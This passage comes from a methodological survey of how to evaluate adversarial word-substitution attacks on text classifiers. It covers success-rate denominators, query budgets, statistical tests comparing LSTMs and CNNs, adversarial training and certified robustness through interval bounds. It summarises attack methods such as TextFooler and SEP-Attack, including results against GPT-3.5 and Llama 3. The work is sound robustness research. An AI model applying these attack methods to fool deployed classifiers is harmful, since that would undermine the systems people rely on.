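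TextAttack's default settings suit a quick trial better than a published test. According to its *Attacker API Reference*, a run covers the first ten texts in the dataset, without shuffling, and has no query limit unless the attack sets one. With ten texts, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 points. If the dataset lists all its negative reviews first, the run may test only negative reviews.

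Two optional settings change which texts a run includes. One replaces skipped texts until the attack has tried a chosen number of correctly classified ones. This gives a success rate with a known $C$, but an LSTM and a CNN will skip different texts, so their samples will differ. The other setting continues the run until the attack has succeeded a chosen number of times. Such a run always stops on a success, which raises the reported success rate. The effect is small if the chosen number is in the hundreds and large if it is only a few. If the true rate is 50% and the run stops at the first success, the average reported rate is 69%.

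OpenAttack, Zeng and colleagues' toolkit, can report the success rate, the share of words changed, the number of queries and the running time. It can also measure the altered texts' fluency (how predictable they are to the language model GPT-2), grammar errors, similarity in meaning to the originals, and edit distance from them. Evaluators can add their own measures, and OpenAttack's *Customized Measurement* gives the code for one that records the length of each attacked text.

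OpenAttack's success rate needs more care than TextAttack's because its evaluation code divides the number of successes by the number of texts passed in. Its summary doesn't report the number of skipped texts, clean accuracy or after-attack accuracy. If somebody passed in all 200 sentences from the LSTM example, the 128 real successes would give a rate of 64.0%. Depending on how the attack treats the 43 sentences that the LSTM already got wrong, up to 43 more could count as successes, which would raise the rate to as much as 85.5%. The correct rate is 81.5%, or 128 of the 157 sentences that the LSTM classified correctly. Evaluators should therefore remove misclassified texts before the run and record how many they removed.

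The averages in an OpenAttack summary can also have different denominators. OpenAttack leaves out missing values, so if a measure has no value for failed attacks, its average covers only the successful ones. Queries and running time always have a value, so their averages cover every text. If the evaluator sets a query limit, the summary shows how many texts exceeded it.

Neither toolkit can make the published figures comparable if the measures are inconsistent. In Zeng and colleagues' own test on SST-2, the particle-swarm attack changed 14% of the words and TextFooler 11%, but their average edit distances were 2.9 and 14.1. The most likely explanation is that one distance is in words and the other in characters. BAE has a word modification rate of 68% but an edit distance of 5.4. This may be because BAE can insert words, and a program that compares the original and altered texts position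 by position would count every word after an insertion as changed.

### A reporting checklist

A report on an attack should include the following, separately for each classifier and dataset.

1. The number of texts tested, how the evaluator chose them, and the number in each class.
2. The three counts $N$, $C$ and $S$. Anyone can work out the accuracies and the success rate from these, including with a different denominator.
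3. Clean accuracy on the attacked sample. Accuracy on the full test set can go beside it, with a label.
4. After-attack accuracy and success rate, each with a 95% interval. Give drops in percentage points.
5. The attack's access to the classifier, its source of substitutes and all its constraints, including how it rounds a limit on changed words.
6. The query budget, the number of texts on which the attack ran out of queries, and how the totals treat them.
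7. Perturbation rate and similarity, with the number of texts behind each average. For a comparison of attacks, add the averages over the texts that all of them flipped.
8. Mean queries over all attacked texts, and over successes if earlier papers used that figure.
9. For several attacks, the result of each one and the per-text worst case. Don't average attacks with different access.
10. The number of runs, the random seeds, and the version of the toolkit.
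11. The share of successes that human judges accepted as valid, with the number of texts they read.
12. A file with one line per text, giving its identifier, correct label, original prediction, altered version, new prediction and number of queries.

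## Comparing an LSTM with a CNN

Published results differ on whether LSTMs or CNNs are easier to fool. The table combines results from the attack papers with three from *Less is More* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which tested attacks on both designs using IMDB reviews. Every entry is an attack success rate, some calculated from the published accuracies.

| Study | Attack | Reviews | CNN | LSTM | Looks weaker |
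|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | PWWS | IMDB | 93.6% | 97.6% | LSTM |
| Jin and colleagues | TextFooler | MR | 96.4% | 96.2% | CNN |
| Jin and colleagues | TextFooler | IMDB | 100.0% | 99.7% | CNN |
| Jin and colleagues | TextFooler | Yelp | 98.8% | 97.8% | CNN |
| Garg and Ramakrishnan | BAE | MR | 72.9% | 70.2% | CNN |
| Singh and colleagues | BAE | MR | 64.1% | 68.0% | LSTM |
| Singh and colleagues | A2T | MR | 42.4% | 50.5% | LSTM |
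| Singh and colleagues | GAversary | MR | 92.4% | 91.0% | CNN |
| Chen and colleagues | OASIS | SST-2 | 52.3% | 38.7% | CNN |
| Chen and colleagues | OASIS | Yelp | 85.2% | 89.3% | LSTM |
| Liu and colleagues | TextFooler, 100 queries | MR | 64.6% | 76.1% | LSTM |
| Liu and colleagues | TextFooler, 100 queries | Yelp | 22.5% | 29.7% | LSTM |
| Liu and colleagues | TextFooler, 100 queries | IMDB | 10.2% | 7.4% | CNN |
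| Lu and colleagues | PWWS | IMDB | 97.4% | 97.3% | CNN |
| Lu and colleagues | TextFooler | IMDB | 93.5% | 90.6% | CNN |
| Lu and colleagues | Local search | IMDB | 97.7% | 99.0% | LSTM |

The CNN looks weaker in nine rows and the LSTM in seven. More than half of the differences are under three points.

Whether the LSTM or the CNN is weaker can depend on the attack. Singh and colleagues tested the same CNN and LSTM against all three attacks on MR. The LSTM was weaker under BAE and A2T, and the CNN was weaker under GAversary. On news articles, where they used another pair of networks, the weaker network also changed with the attack. A2T left the news CNN at 82.2% accuracy and the LSTM at 77.5%, while GAversary left the CNN at 56.9% and the LSTM at 62.1%. The two were almost equally accurate under BAE.

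Switching to a different review dataset can also reverse which design is more vulnerable. Chen and colleagues ran ten attacks and combinations of attacks on both designs. On SST-2, all ten succeeded more often against the CNN. On Yelp, eight succeeded more often against the LSTM, one succeeded equally often against both, and only LimeAttack succeeded more often against the CNN. One combination, which tries TextFooler when its first attack fails, flipped 48.2% of the CNN's predictions and 35.2% of the LSTM's on SST-2. On Yelp, it flipped 33.5% of the CNN's and 74.5% of the LSTM's.

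Tests of the same attack on the same dataset can disagree about which model is more vulnerable. On MR, BAE did better against the CNN in Garg and Ramakrishnan's test but better against the LSTM in Singh and colleagues' test.

Within one study, though, the same network is often the weaker one throughout. In the SEP-Attack paper, Liu and colleagues ran six query-based attacks on three sentiment datasets, and the LSTM was weaker in 15 of the 18 comparisons. One of the three exceptions, TextBugger on Yelp, is probably a misprint, because its success rates are the same as those on MR (45.9% for BERT, 62.0% for the LSTM and 54.4% for the CNN) with the LSTM and CNN figures swapped. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, found the CNN slightly weaker on every dataset they tried. One would expect results to agree within a study but differ between studies if the order depends mostly on the particular networks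 and settings.

The models' structures might explain the differences. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) argues that an LSTM amplifies a change by carrying it forward, while a CNN's windows don't affect one another. One substitution also affects a much larger share of those windows in a short text than in a long one. If structure were the main cause, the CNN should do relatively badly on short texts and the LSTM on long ones.

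Chen and colleagues' results fit that prediction on SST-2 and Yelp but not on Yahoo questions. The Yahoo questions average 151 words, slightly more than the Yelp reviews, yet OASIS succeeded against 79.8% of the CNN's correct predictions and 66.1% of the LSTM's. The 100-query TextFooler results contradict the prediction for both short and long texts, with the LSTM weaker on short MR sentences and the CNN weaker on long IMDB reviews.

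### Differences between two numbers near zero

On MR, TextFooler left the CNN with 2.8% accuracy and the LSTM with 3.1%. With 1,000 sentences, that is 28 correct predictions against 31. If the two results came from separate samples, the margin of error on the difference would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.028 \times 0.972}{1000} + \frac{0.031 \times 0.969}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 points, five times the difference itself. If the true accuracies really were 2.8% and 3.1%, an evaluator would need about 50,000 sentences per classifier for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MR has fewer than 11,000.

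An attack this strong can show that both classifiers are easy to break, but not which one is more robust. Their after-attack accuracies differed by 0.3 points on IMDB and 1.0 on Yelp, so those results are also of little use for ranking the two classifiers.

The direction of the gap in Jin and colleagues' results is a little more informative than its size. After the attack, the CNN was less accurate than the LSTM on all three sentiment datasets, on news topics (1.5% against 3.8%) and on fake news (15.9% against 16.4%). If the designs were equally robust and the five datasets were independent trials, one design would do worse on all five one time in 16. The CNN was also weaker in Lu and colleagues' tests of TextFooler and in the 2021 tests of local search on MR.

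TextFooler may well be slightly more effective against CNNs than against LSTMs when it has enough queries. But that finding would cover only one attack on a fairly standard pair of networks, and Lu and colleagues' local search did better against the LSTM.

### When the budget decides the result

The SEP-Attack paper limited TextFooler to 100 queries, less than half of what it needs to rank the words of a 215-word review. On any review of 100 words or more, TextFooler ran out of queries before it finished the ranking. Its success rates on IMDB, 10.2% against the CNN and 7.4% against the LSTM, therefore depend heavily on how many short reviews were in the sample. Without that limit, TextFooler flipped nearly every correct prediction that Jin and colleagues' two networks made on IMDB.

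The 2.8-point difference between the designs is also too small to mean much. Liu and colleagues used 500 reviews, and clean accuracy was 85.6% for the CNN and 86.7% for the LSTM. The attack therefore flipped about 44 reviews for one model and 32 for the other, and the margin of error on the difference is roughly 3.8 points. With the same budget, the other five query-based attacks all did better against the LSTM. HQA-Attack, for example, succeeded on 42.4% of the LSTM's reviews and 31.5% of the CNN's.

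Ranking the words in a 20-word MR sentence takes 21 queries, which leaves 79 of a 100-query budget for testing substitutes. That is enough for many sentences but not all. Jin and colleagues' attack used an average of 123 queries on the CNN and 126 on the LSTM, so with a limit of 100, a few extra queries make a large difference.

Guo and colleagues' tests of TextFooler on an LSTM suggest how much a query limit can affect the comparison. The attack's success rate rose from 27.0% with 50 queries to 79.0% with 100, or about one percentage point per query. If attacking a CNN took a dozen more queries per sentence than attacking an LSTM, the success rate on the CNN could be about 12 points lower at the same budget, even if the attack would eventually flip the same number of sentences for both. That is roughly the gap on MR in the SEP-Attack paper (64.6% against 76.1%).

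A larger query budget can close such a gap between the CNN and the LSTM. With 100 queries, HQA-Attack succeeded on 45.1% of Yelp reviews against the CNN and 54.3% against the LSTM. With 1,000 queries, in Chen and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 81.4% against both. The two sets of tests used different networks and constraints, so the comparison is loose.

Plotting the success rate at many budgets separates speed from eventual success. Chen and colleagues do this for budgets from 100 to 900, but only with a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 as the target. Their curves for different limits on changed words cover Qwen2.5 and DistilBERT, but not the CNN or the LSTM.

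### Classifiers that start from different accuracies

On MR, the CNN's clean accuracy was 11 points higher than the LSTM's in the SEP-Attack paper (94.6% versus 83.6%), but about two points lower in Jin and colleagues' tests (79.9% versus 82.2%).

The two success rates cover different sentences because the models' accuracies differ by 11 points. Out of 500 MR sentences, TextFooler had about 473 to attack for the CNN and 418 for the LSTM, so at least 55 sentences counted only for the CNN. It flipped the CNN's prediction on about 306 of its 473 sentences and the LSTM's on 318 of its 418.

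If the CNN correctly classified every sentence that the LSTM did, they share 418 correct sentences, and the CNN has 55 more. If all 55 were among the 306 that the attack flipped, its success rate against the CNN on the shared sentences was 251 out of 418, or 60.0%. If none were, it was 306 out of 418, or 73.2%. The gap in attack success between the two models on the shared sentences could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 16 percentage points. The range is wider if the CNN misclassified some of the sentences that the LSTM got right.

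Using after-attack accuracy instead doesn't fix this. It would be about 33% for the CNN and 20% for the LSTM, but part of that difference existed before the attack. Jin and colleagues also observed that more accurate models were generally harder to fool, so whatever makes one network more accurate may also help it resist attacks.

### Attacks that change with the target

SEP-Attack's results for the LSTM and the CNN are hard to compare because the two classifiers faced different attackers. The CNN was one of the surrogates when the LSTM was the target, and vice versa. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of Yelp reviews against the LSTM and 82.9% against the CNN, but the gap may be due to the CNN being the more useful surrogate. Liu and colleagues could have avoided this problem by using BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa as surrogates for both targets.

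Transfer results have a similar weakness. Jin and colleagues took IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool one classifier and gave them to another. The CNN correctly classified 74.9% of the reviews altered for the LSTM, while the LSTM correctly classified 84.9% of those altered for the CNN. The CNN scored lower, but it also received more heavily altered texts, because TextFooler had changed 5.1% of the words to fool the LSTM and only 3.5% to fool the CNN.

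Reviews altered to fool BERT make a fairer test because both classifiers received the same ones. The CNN's accuracy on them was 84.1% and the LSTM's was 85.1%. Some of the errors would probably have occurred on the original reviews too, since both classifiers misclassified some of those.

An undated student project, *Crafting Adversarial Attacks on Recurrent Neural Networks* by Anderson, Bartolo and Tandon, has the same problem in a more obvious form. It compared an LSTM with two simpler classifiers that only count words, a support vector machine and naive Bayes. Naive Bayes learns how strongly each word points to a positive or negative review. One attack used these weights to replace the words that most supported the correct label with the words that had the strongest opposite weight. The replacements weren't synonyms. The most negative words included "uwe" and "boll", presumably from the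 film director Uwe Boll.

Replacing five words lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 82.2% to 59.4%, and the two simpler classifiers did worse. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the LSTM was much more resilient. But they had taken the attack words from one of the simpler classifiers, and the other used the same kind of input. When they used the LSTM's gradients to design an attack, its accuracy fell to 39.9% on a subset of the reviews.

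A simpler version of their attack replaced only the first word of each review and had almost no effect on the LSTM. The word's position may explain this, because their LSTM made its prediction from its output at the last word, as many as 249 steps later, whereas a word-counting classifier gives a word the same weight wherever it appears. An attack that tends to replace words near the beginning of a text could bias a comparison with a CNN in the same way.

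### Vectors, confidence and luck in training

Ren and colleagues' LSTM did worse than their CNN under all five attacks, but it also had longer word vectors (128 numbers against 50), so their results can't show whether the recurrent layer or the longer vectors made it weaker.

Vocabulary also affects the comparison, because a network with a smaller vocabulary can't tell as many of the attacker's substitutes apart. An evaluator can give both networks the same vocabulary and starting word vectors. The vectors will still differ if they change during training, so the test is worth running with fixed vectors too.

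Two classifiers can also make the same predictions with different confidence, which affects some attacks but not others. In the invented review "The story is charming and beautifully filmed", PWWS replaced "beautifully" (score 0.038) before "filmed" (0.034). Suppose another classifier always gives the same label, but the difference between its two logits is three times as large. The original review's probability of being positive rises from 90% to 99.9%. PWWS now replaces "filmed" first, because the saliencies have shrunk, making the weights almost equal.

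Stretching the scores wouldn't change TextFooler's ranking in this case, because it sorts words by how far deleting each one lowers the same starting probability. The exception is a classifier so confident that the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1 both before and after a word is deleted. The fall is then zero for every such word, so TextFooler can't rank them.

The starting weights and the order of the training examples are random, so results can vary between training runs. Suppose an evaluator trains five networks of each design, changing only the random seed. The same attack succeeds on 64%, 71%, 67%, 60% and 69% of reviews against the LSTMs, and on 66%, 61%, 70%, 58% and 63% against the CNNs. The averages are 66.2% and 63.6%, and the margin of error on the difference is about 6.5 points, so there is no good evidence that the designs differ. An evaluator who trained only one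 of each could have found the LSTM weaker by 13 points or the CNN weaker by 10.

The training method, too, can change which network is more accurate under attack. Lu and colleagues also trained their networks on altered reviews. When they used gradients to choose the substitutions, the LSTM was more accurate than the CNN under all three attacks, by 0.5 to 2.4 points. When they chose substitutions by how rare the words were, the CNN was more accurate under all three, by 1.8 to 2.4 points.

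Their main finding suggests that LSTMs and CNNs share a weakness to rare phrases, which may matter more than their differences. They collected altered texts from six attacks on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT, and counted how often each pair of neighbouring words occurred in the training data. In 93.5% of the altered texts, the average pair was rarer than in the original. They also made random substitutions in IMDB reviews and found that a CNN did worse when the new phrases were rarer than when they were more common.

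The 93.5% is less striking than it sounds, because people tend to write common phrases and nearly any substitution will produce a rarer one. Still, both the LSTM and the CNN are trained on few examples of such rare phrases.

### A paired test

When both classifiers are tested on the same reviews, the evaluator should compare their results review by review. Many of the same reviews are usually hard for both classifiers, and reviews on which they agree can't show which is weaker, so McNemar's test uses only the reviews on which they disagree.

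Suppose an LSTM and a CNN both classify the same 850 reviews correctly, and an attack has these results:

| | Attack flips the CNN | Attack fails on the CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Attack flips the LSTM | 480 | 90 |
| Attack fails on the LSTM | 60 | 220 |

The attack succeeds on 570 reviews against the LSTM (67.1%) and 540 against the CNN (63.5%). They disagree on 150 reviews. If neither classifier were weaker, each of those would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $b = 90$ and $c = 60$, the test statistic is

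$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(90-60)^2}{90+60} = 6.0$$

A test statistic above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and one of 6.0 or more about 1.4% of the time. The difference is 3.5 points, with a margin of error of about 2.8 points. If the evaluator wrongly treated the results as two separate samples, the margin would be 4.5 points, too wide to distinguish the difference from chance.

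Success rates alone aren't enough to run the test. With the same totals of 570 and 540, the attack could have flipped 200 reviews for the LSTM only and 170 for the CNN only. The statistic would then be 2.4, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Even without the result for each text, the totals sometimes limit how strong the evidence can be. On MR, the CNN still classified 28 sentences correctly after TextFooler, and the LSTM 31. Assuming that Jin and colleagues used the same sentences for both models, the difference would be clearest if the LSTM got the CNN's 28 right and three more. With so few disagreements, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly. Three tosses all come up the same way a quarter of the time. On IMDB, the CNN had no correct predictions left and the LSTM had three, so the probability is also a quarter. The Yelp result, 11 correct reviews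 for the CNN and 21 for the LSTM, could be strong or fairly weak evidence, depending on how many reviews both models got right.

McNemar's test can show that a particular trained LSTM is more vulnerable than a particular trained CNN to a given attack, but it can't show that the same would be true of another LSTM and CNN.

### What a fair comparison would need

A claim about LSTMs or CNNs in general should hold for newly trained networks, so the evaluator should test several of each. Five of each would be a reasonable start, and ten would be better. They should all have the same training reviews, vocabulary, text length limit and initial word vectors. The evaluator should tune both designs on separate validation reviews until their accuracies on unaltered reviews are within about one percentage point of each other. If one design can't reach the other's accuracy, the evaluator should report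 the gap and could also test a deliberately less accurate version of the better design.

The attack should run on the same texts for every network. Using only texts that all the networks classify correctly gives the success rates the same denominator, but it leaves out the hardest texts, so the rates will probably be lower than on an ordinary sample. It is best to report both the success rates on these texts and the after-attack accuracy on the full sample.

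The substitutes and constraints must not depend on the target. The evaluator can list the allowed substitutes for every word before the attack starts and use that list for all the networks. If the attack needs surrogates, the evaluator should either exclude LSTMs and CNNs from them or use the same set for every target.

The evaluator then plots attack success against the limits on queries and on changed words. An attack such as TextFooler takes the same steps in the same order whatever the query limit, so one run with a large query budget gives the whole query curve. The evaluator records how many queries each success took and counts the successes within 50, 100, 200 and so on. The curve for changed words needs a separate run at each limit, because an attack that stopped after six changes might have succeeded with four under a tighter limit.

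If the attack's success rate is higher against the LSTM at every budget and every limit, the evaluator can reasonably call the LSTM weaker against that attack. If the curves cross, there is no single ranking, and the useful result is the point where they cross. Either way, the evaluator needs to test several attacks, because which of Singh and colleagues' networks was weaker depended on the attack. The statistical comparison should treat each trained network as one observation, with McNemar's test as a check on individual pairs.

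The evaluator should test more than one version of each design. A max-pooled LSTM may have more in common with a CNN than with an LSTM that uses only its final hidden states. Testing both kinds of LSTM, and CNNs with different filter widths, would show whether recurrence affects robustness or only the way the network summarises the text does.

### The closest published comparisons

Lu and colleagues' test on IMDB meets some of these conditions. The CNN and LSTM had similar clean accuracies (88.7% and 87.4%), and the test used the same set of substitutes throughout. The results were close, and neither network did better under every attack. The CNN's after-attack accuracy was 2.3% under PWWS, 5.8% under TextFooler and 2.0% under local search, while the LSTM's was 2.4%, 8.2% and 0.9%. Singh and colleagues' MR networks also had similar accuracies (76.8% and 77.9%), and again neither did better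 consistently.

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) made a better-controlled comparison of a different pair of designs in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, testing an LSTM against BERT on Yelp. BERT is built on self-attention, in which the network computes how much each word should draw on every other word. BERT is also normally pretrained, so a difference between it and an LSTM could come from the design or the pretraining. To separate the two effects, they also trained a small BERT with three layers and no pretraining. Clean accuracy was 90.7% for the LSTM, 93.7% for BERT and 87.3% for the small BERT.

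They attacked 100 reviews that all three networks had classified correctly, and changed one word in each. The attacks chose the word and its replacement in different ways:

| How the attack works | LSTM | BERT | Small BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries synonyms for each word in turn | 27% | 6% | 15% |
| Replaces the word with the most attention | 62% | 17% | 35% |
| Replaces the word with the least attention | 16% | 11% | 32% |
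| Replaces the word whose removal matters most | 79% | 52% | 53% |

In the last row, the small BERT did much better than the LSTM, although it had no pretraining and was less accurate on unaltered reviews. This is reasonable evidence that something about self-attention helped. Both networks were tested on the same 100 reviews, so the totals limit how many reviews could have flipped for only one of them. In the least favourable case, the attack would have flipped 47 reviews for the LSTM only and 21 for the small BERT only, which still gives a McNemar's statistic of 9.9.

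The order reverses when the attack replaces the word with the least attention. The small BERT was twice as vulnerable as the LSTM, at 32% against 16%. The statistic is 5.3 in the least favourable case, so this difference probably isn't a sampling accident either. But "attention" means different things in the two networks. The LSTM has one attention layer near its output, while the scores for BERT came from its first layer, averaged over several sets of attention scores. A word with little attention in that first layer could still matter a great deal in later layers.

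The large gap in the last row also shrinks once people read the altered texts. The attack in that row could use any word in the vocabulary, including one with the opposite meaning. Hsieh and colleagues tried a version that chose the word that changed the sentence's vector least, and it succeeded on 78% of reviews against the LSTM and 50% against BERT. Human raters gave the original label in only 52.1% of responses to the LSTM's altered texts, compared with 68.8% for BERT's. Multiplying each success rate by the matching share of responses gives a rough real-error rate of 41% for the LSTM and 34% for BERT, which reduces the gap from 28 points to about 6.

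Their similarity rule is probably part of the reason. They say BERT's sentence vectors reflect meaning better and so produce more natural texts. The rule therefore seems to have been stricter in practice for BERT than for the LSTM. A fixed list of substitutes would prevent this difference.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) compares a bidirectional LSTM with BERT and with a RoBERTa model already trained to resist attacks. The tasks involved misinformation, not sentiment. BeamAttack uses beam search and can delete words as well as replace them. It succeeded on nearly every text, so the researchers looked at how many words it had to change. Among successes with one to three changes, the LSTM was the most vulnerable and RoBERTa the least. Among those with four or more, the order was reversed.

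That reversal doesn't mean the LSTM becomes more robust when an attacker may change more words. Suppose an attack eventually flips all 100 texts for both classifiers. With the LSTM, 90 texts need at most three changes and 10 need more, while with RoBERTa the counts are 60 and 40. RoBERTa has more successes in the second group only because it had fewer in the first. The LSTM is weaker at a limit of three changes, where the attack flips 90 of its texts and 60 of RoBERTa's, and the two are equal without a limit. Success curves should therefore count every text that the attack can flip within a limit, not only those that need exactly that many changes.

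Fazla and colleagues also tuned the attack separately for each target. For propaganda detection, it kept up to 25 versions at a time for the LSTM and 60 for BERT and RoBERTa. It used an average of 593 queries on the LSTM, 1,373 on BERT and 10,287 on RoBERTa. On a fact-checking task, however, it used 1,549 on the LSTM and only 499 on RoBERTa. A nearly perfect success rate doesn't show these differences in tuning and query count.

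### Rankings that hold up better

Larger differences between classifiers, such as those between BERT and the two older networks, are more consistent. TextFooler left BERT with higher accuracy than the CNN and the LSTM on all five of Jin and colleagues' classification datasets. Singh and colleagues found the same under all three of their attacks, on both film reviews and news. In the SEP-Attack paper, BERT had a lower attack success rate than both older networks in 17 of the 18 sentiment comparisons using query-based attacks, and the difference in the remaining comparison was 0.2 points.

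Fazla and colleagues found a similar pattern with older attacks. BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words using BERT's suggestions, and DeepWordBug, which misspells words, both succeeded most often against the LSTM on all five misinformation tasks. These studies used different networks, attacks and datasets, so their agreement is stronger evidence than ten attacks on one pair of networks would be.

However, BERT's advantage depends partly on the attack, and a more thorough search can remove most or all of it. In Lu and colleagues' IMDB test, BERT kept 34.7% accuracy under PWWS and 36.2% under TextFooler, both ranked attacks, while the older networks kept less than 10%. Under the more thorough local search, BERT kept only 3.5%. On news articles, local search left BERT with 50.2% accuracy, below both the CNN (52.1%) and the LSTM (55.3%).

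SEP-Attack is another exception. It succeeded on 93.0% of Yelp reviews against BERT and 82.9% against the CNN. Liu and colleagues also tried it on three newer models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, apparently with the same surrogates they had used for BERT. Its success rates on Yelp reviews were lower against these models, between 64.4% and 72.9%.

The clearest exceptions to this pattern are the OASIS results on SST-2. OASIS succeeded on 44.8% of sentences against DistilBERT and 48.7% against Qwen2.5 without any sentiment training, both higher than the LSTM's 38.7% but lower than the CNN's 52.3%. The pattern holds on Yelp, where OASIS succeeded on at least 85% of reviews against the older networks, 75.1% against DistilBERT, and a smaller share against Qwen2.5.

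The size of these exceptions depends on the attack. HQA-Attack succeeded on 43.8% of SST-2 sentences against DistilBERT and 28.4% against the LSTM, while LeapAttack succeeded on 18.7% and 29.6%. If the samples were as small as they appear from the decimals in the OASIS paper, a difference between two of these rates has a margin of error of about 14 points, which HQA-Attack's 15-point difference barely exceeds. Still, the HQA-Attack result gives no evidence that replacing the LSTM with DistilBERT makes the classifier more robust.

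## Measuring a classifier that has been defended

An evaluator wants to know a defended classifier's robust accuracy, which is the share of test reviews that it labels correctly in every version the attack's rules allow. Full-length reviews have far too many versions to try them all. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues put the median number of versions for an IMDB review at $10^{31}$ in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019).

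Robust accuracy lies between two numbers that can be measured. After-attack accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack might make the classifier mislabel more reviews. Certified accuracy is the share of reviews for which a proof shows that no allowed substitution leads to a wrong label. It is a lower bound, because the method can fail to prove this for a review even when it is true.

When sentences are short and words have few synonyms, an evaluator can test every allowed combination of changes. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) did this for a small CNN on SST sentences. They allowed up to three changes per sentence, either synonyms or typing errors, and compared the exhaustive result with that of HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose its changes.

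| Training | Synonyms: clean | HotFlip | Every version | Typos: clean | HotFlip | Every version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random altered texts added | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

With typos, the adversarially trained network kept 74.9% accuracy under HotFlip, but its robust accuracy was 25.8%. With synonyms, the two accuracies differed by only about two points, but no sentence had more than 5,136 versions, compared with up to 1.4 million for typos. Full-length reviews have far more versions, so a defence tested on them with one attack could easily look much better than it is.

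### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered texts, with their original labels, to the training data. If $L$ is the training error and $A(\theta, x, y)$ is the text that an attack produces from $x$ against a network with weights $\theta$, the aim is to find

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha L(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y)\right]$$

The network's weights change throughout training, so texts altered to fool an earlier version gradually stop being the worst cases for the current one. Yoo and Qi therefore train on unaltered texts for one pass, then rerun their A2T attack before each of three more passes to generate new altered texts amounting to 20% of the training set.

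Jia and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison because running a search at every training step was too slow. Instead, they added four random versions of each review to the training data. This takes little compute, but a random version is rarely the one most likely to fool the classifier.

Yoo and Qi criticize most earlier studies for testing a retrained model only with the attack used in training. Retraining also made their own models more resistant to other attacks in all but five of the cases they tried. Those models were BERT and RoBERTa, so the result may not hold for an LSTM or a CNN.

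### A box around the substitutes

The most obvious way to guarantee that swapping a word for a substitute won't change the prediction is to give them the same vector. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would then share one vector, because a word's substitutes have substitutes of their own. Those words include "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Their alternative, interval bound propagation, keeps the vectors apart and replaces each number in the network with a range. For word $i$ with allowed words $S_i$ (including the original), the range of the vector's $j$-th number is

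$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j$$

where $\phi(w)$ is the vector of word $w$. Together these ranges form a box that contains every allowed vector. The method then works out a range for each later value, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is still above the highest possible score for the other, no combination of substitutions can change the label.

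For a filter with weights $a$ and constant $b$, the range runs from $\mu - r$ to $\mu + r$, where

$$\mu = a \cdot \frac{\ell + u}{2} + b, \qquad r = |a| \cdot \frac{u - \ell}{2}$$

The rectified linear function and max-pooling are easy, because neither output can fall when an input rises. Their ranges come from applying the function to all the lower ends and then to all the upper ends. (The CNN that Jia and colleagues trained averages its windows instead of max-pooling them, which is just as easy.)

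In this invented example, the text is "a sentimental film" and two numbers represent each word. "Sentimental" is (3, 1) and its only substitute, "tearful", is (4, 2). "Film" is (2, 0) and its substitute, "movie", is (1, 0). The word "a" is (0, 0) and can't change. One filter of width 2 has weights (1, −1) for the first word in the window, weights (1, 0) for the second, and a constant of −1.

| Text | First window | Second window | After max-pooling |
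|---|---|---|---|
| a sentimental film | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| a sentimental movie | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a tearful film | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| a tearful movie | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Range from the boxes | 2 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 2 to 4 |

The true maximum is 3, but the method guarantees only that the pooled value won't exceed 4. The box for "sentimental" runs from 3 to 4 in the first coordinate and from 1 to 2 in the second, so it contains the point (4, 1), which isn't the vector of any word but gives the second window its score of 4.

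Suppose the filter responds to complaints. If the network labels the text positive as long as the pooled value stays below 4.5, the proof succeeds. With a limit of 3.5, the proof fails even though the text is just as safe, since no real version has a pooled value above 3.

A network can learn to avoid some of this slack. Jia and colleagues pass each word's vector through a trainable layer before drawing the boxes, so training can move substitutes to positions that fit in a small box. Without that layer, no CNN they trained got above 52.2% certified accuracy on IMDB. A program that labels every review positive would get about 50%, because no substitution can change its output.

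### One step of an LSTM, and two hundred

An LSTM also multiplies values that both have ranges, such as the forget gate and the old cell state. The smallest and largest products must be among the four products of the end points. Suppose that at some word, for one unit:

- the forget gate is between 0.8 and 0.9 and the old cell state between 1.0 and 1.2, so their product is between 0.80 and 1.08;
- the input gate is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the new content between −0.5 and 0.5, so their product is between −0.30 and 0.30.

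The new cell state is then between 0.50 and 1.38, a range 0.88 wide, up from 0.2 before this word. If the output gate is between 0.5 and 0.7, the hidden state is between 0.23 and 0.62, and this range feeds into all the gates at the next word.

Some of that growth is real, because the new word may have substitutes too. The rest comes from treating the gates and the old cell state as if they could vary independently. They all depend on the same earlier words, so there may be no single version of the review that pushes them all to their worst values at once.

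A simpler recurrence shows how much the interval method can overestimate. Let two units hold the values $p$ and $q$, and let each step replace them with $0.7p - 0.7q$ and $0.7p + 0.7q$. The difference between any two starting states shrinks by about 1% per step. But the interval method adds the widths of both ranges and multiplies by 0.7, so ranges of equal width grow by 40% per step. After 20 steps the real difference is 18% smaller than at the start, while the ranges are about 837 times as wide. In a real LSTM the hidden state stays between −1 and 1, so its range stops growing there, but by then the range is too wide to be useful in a proof.

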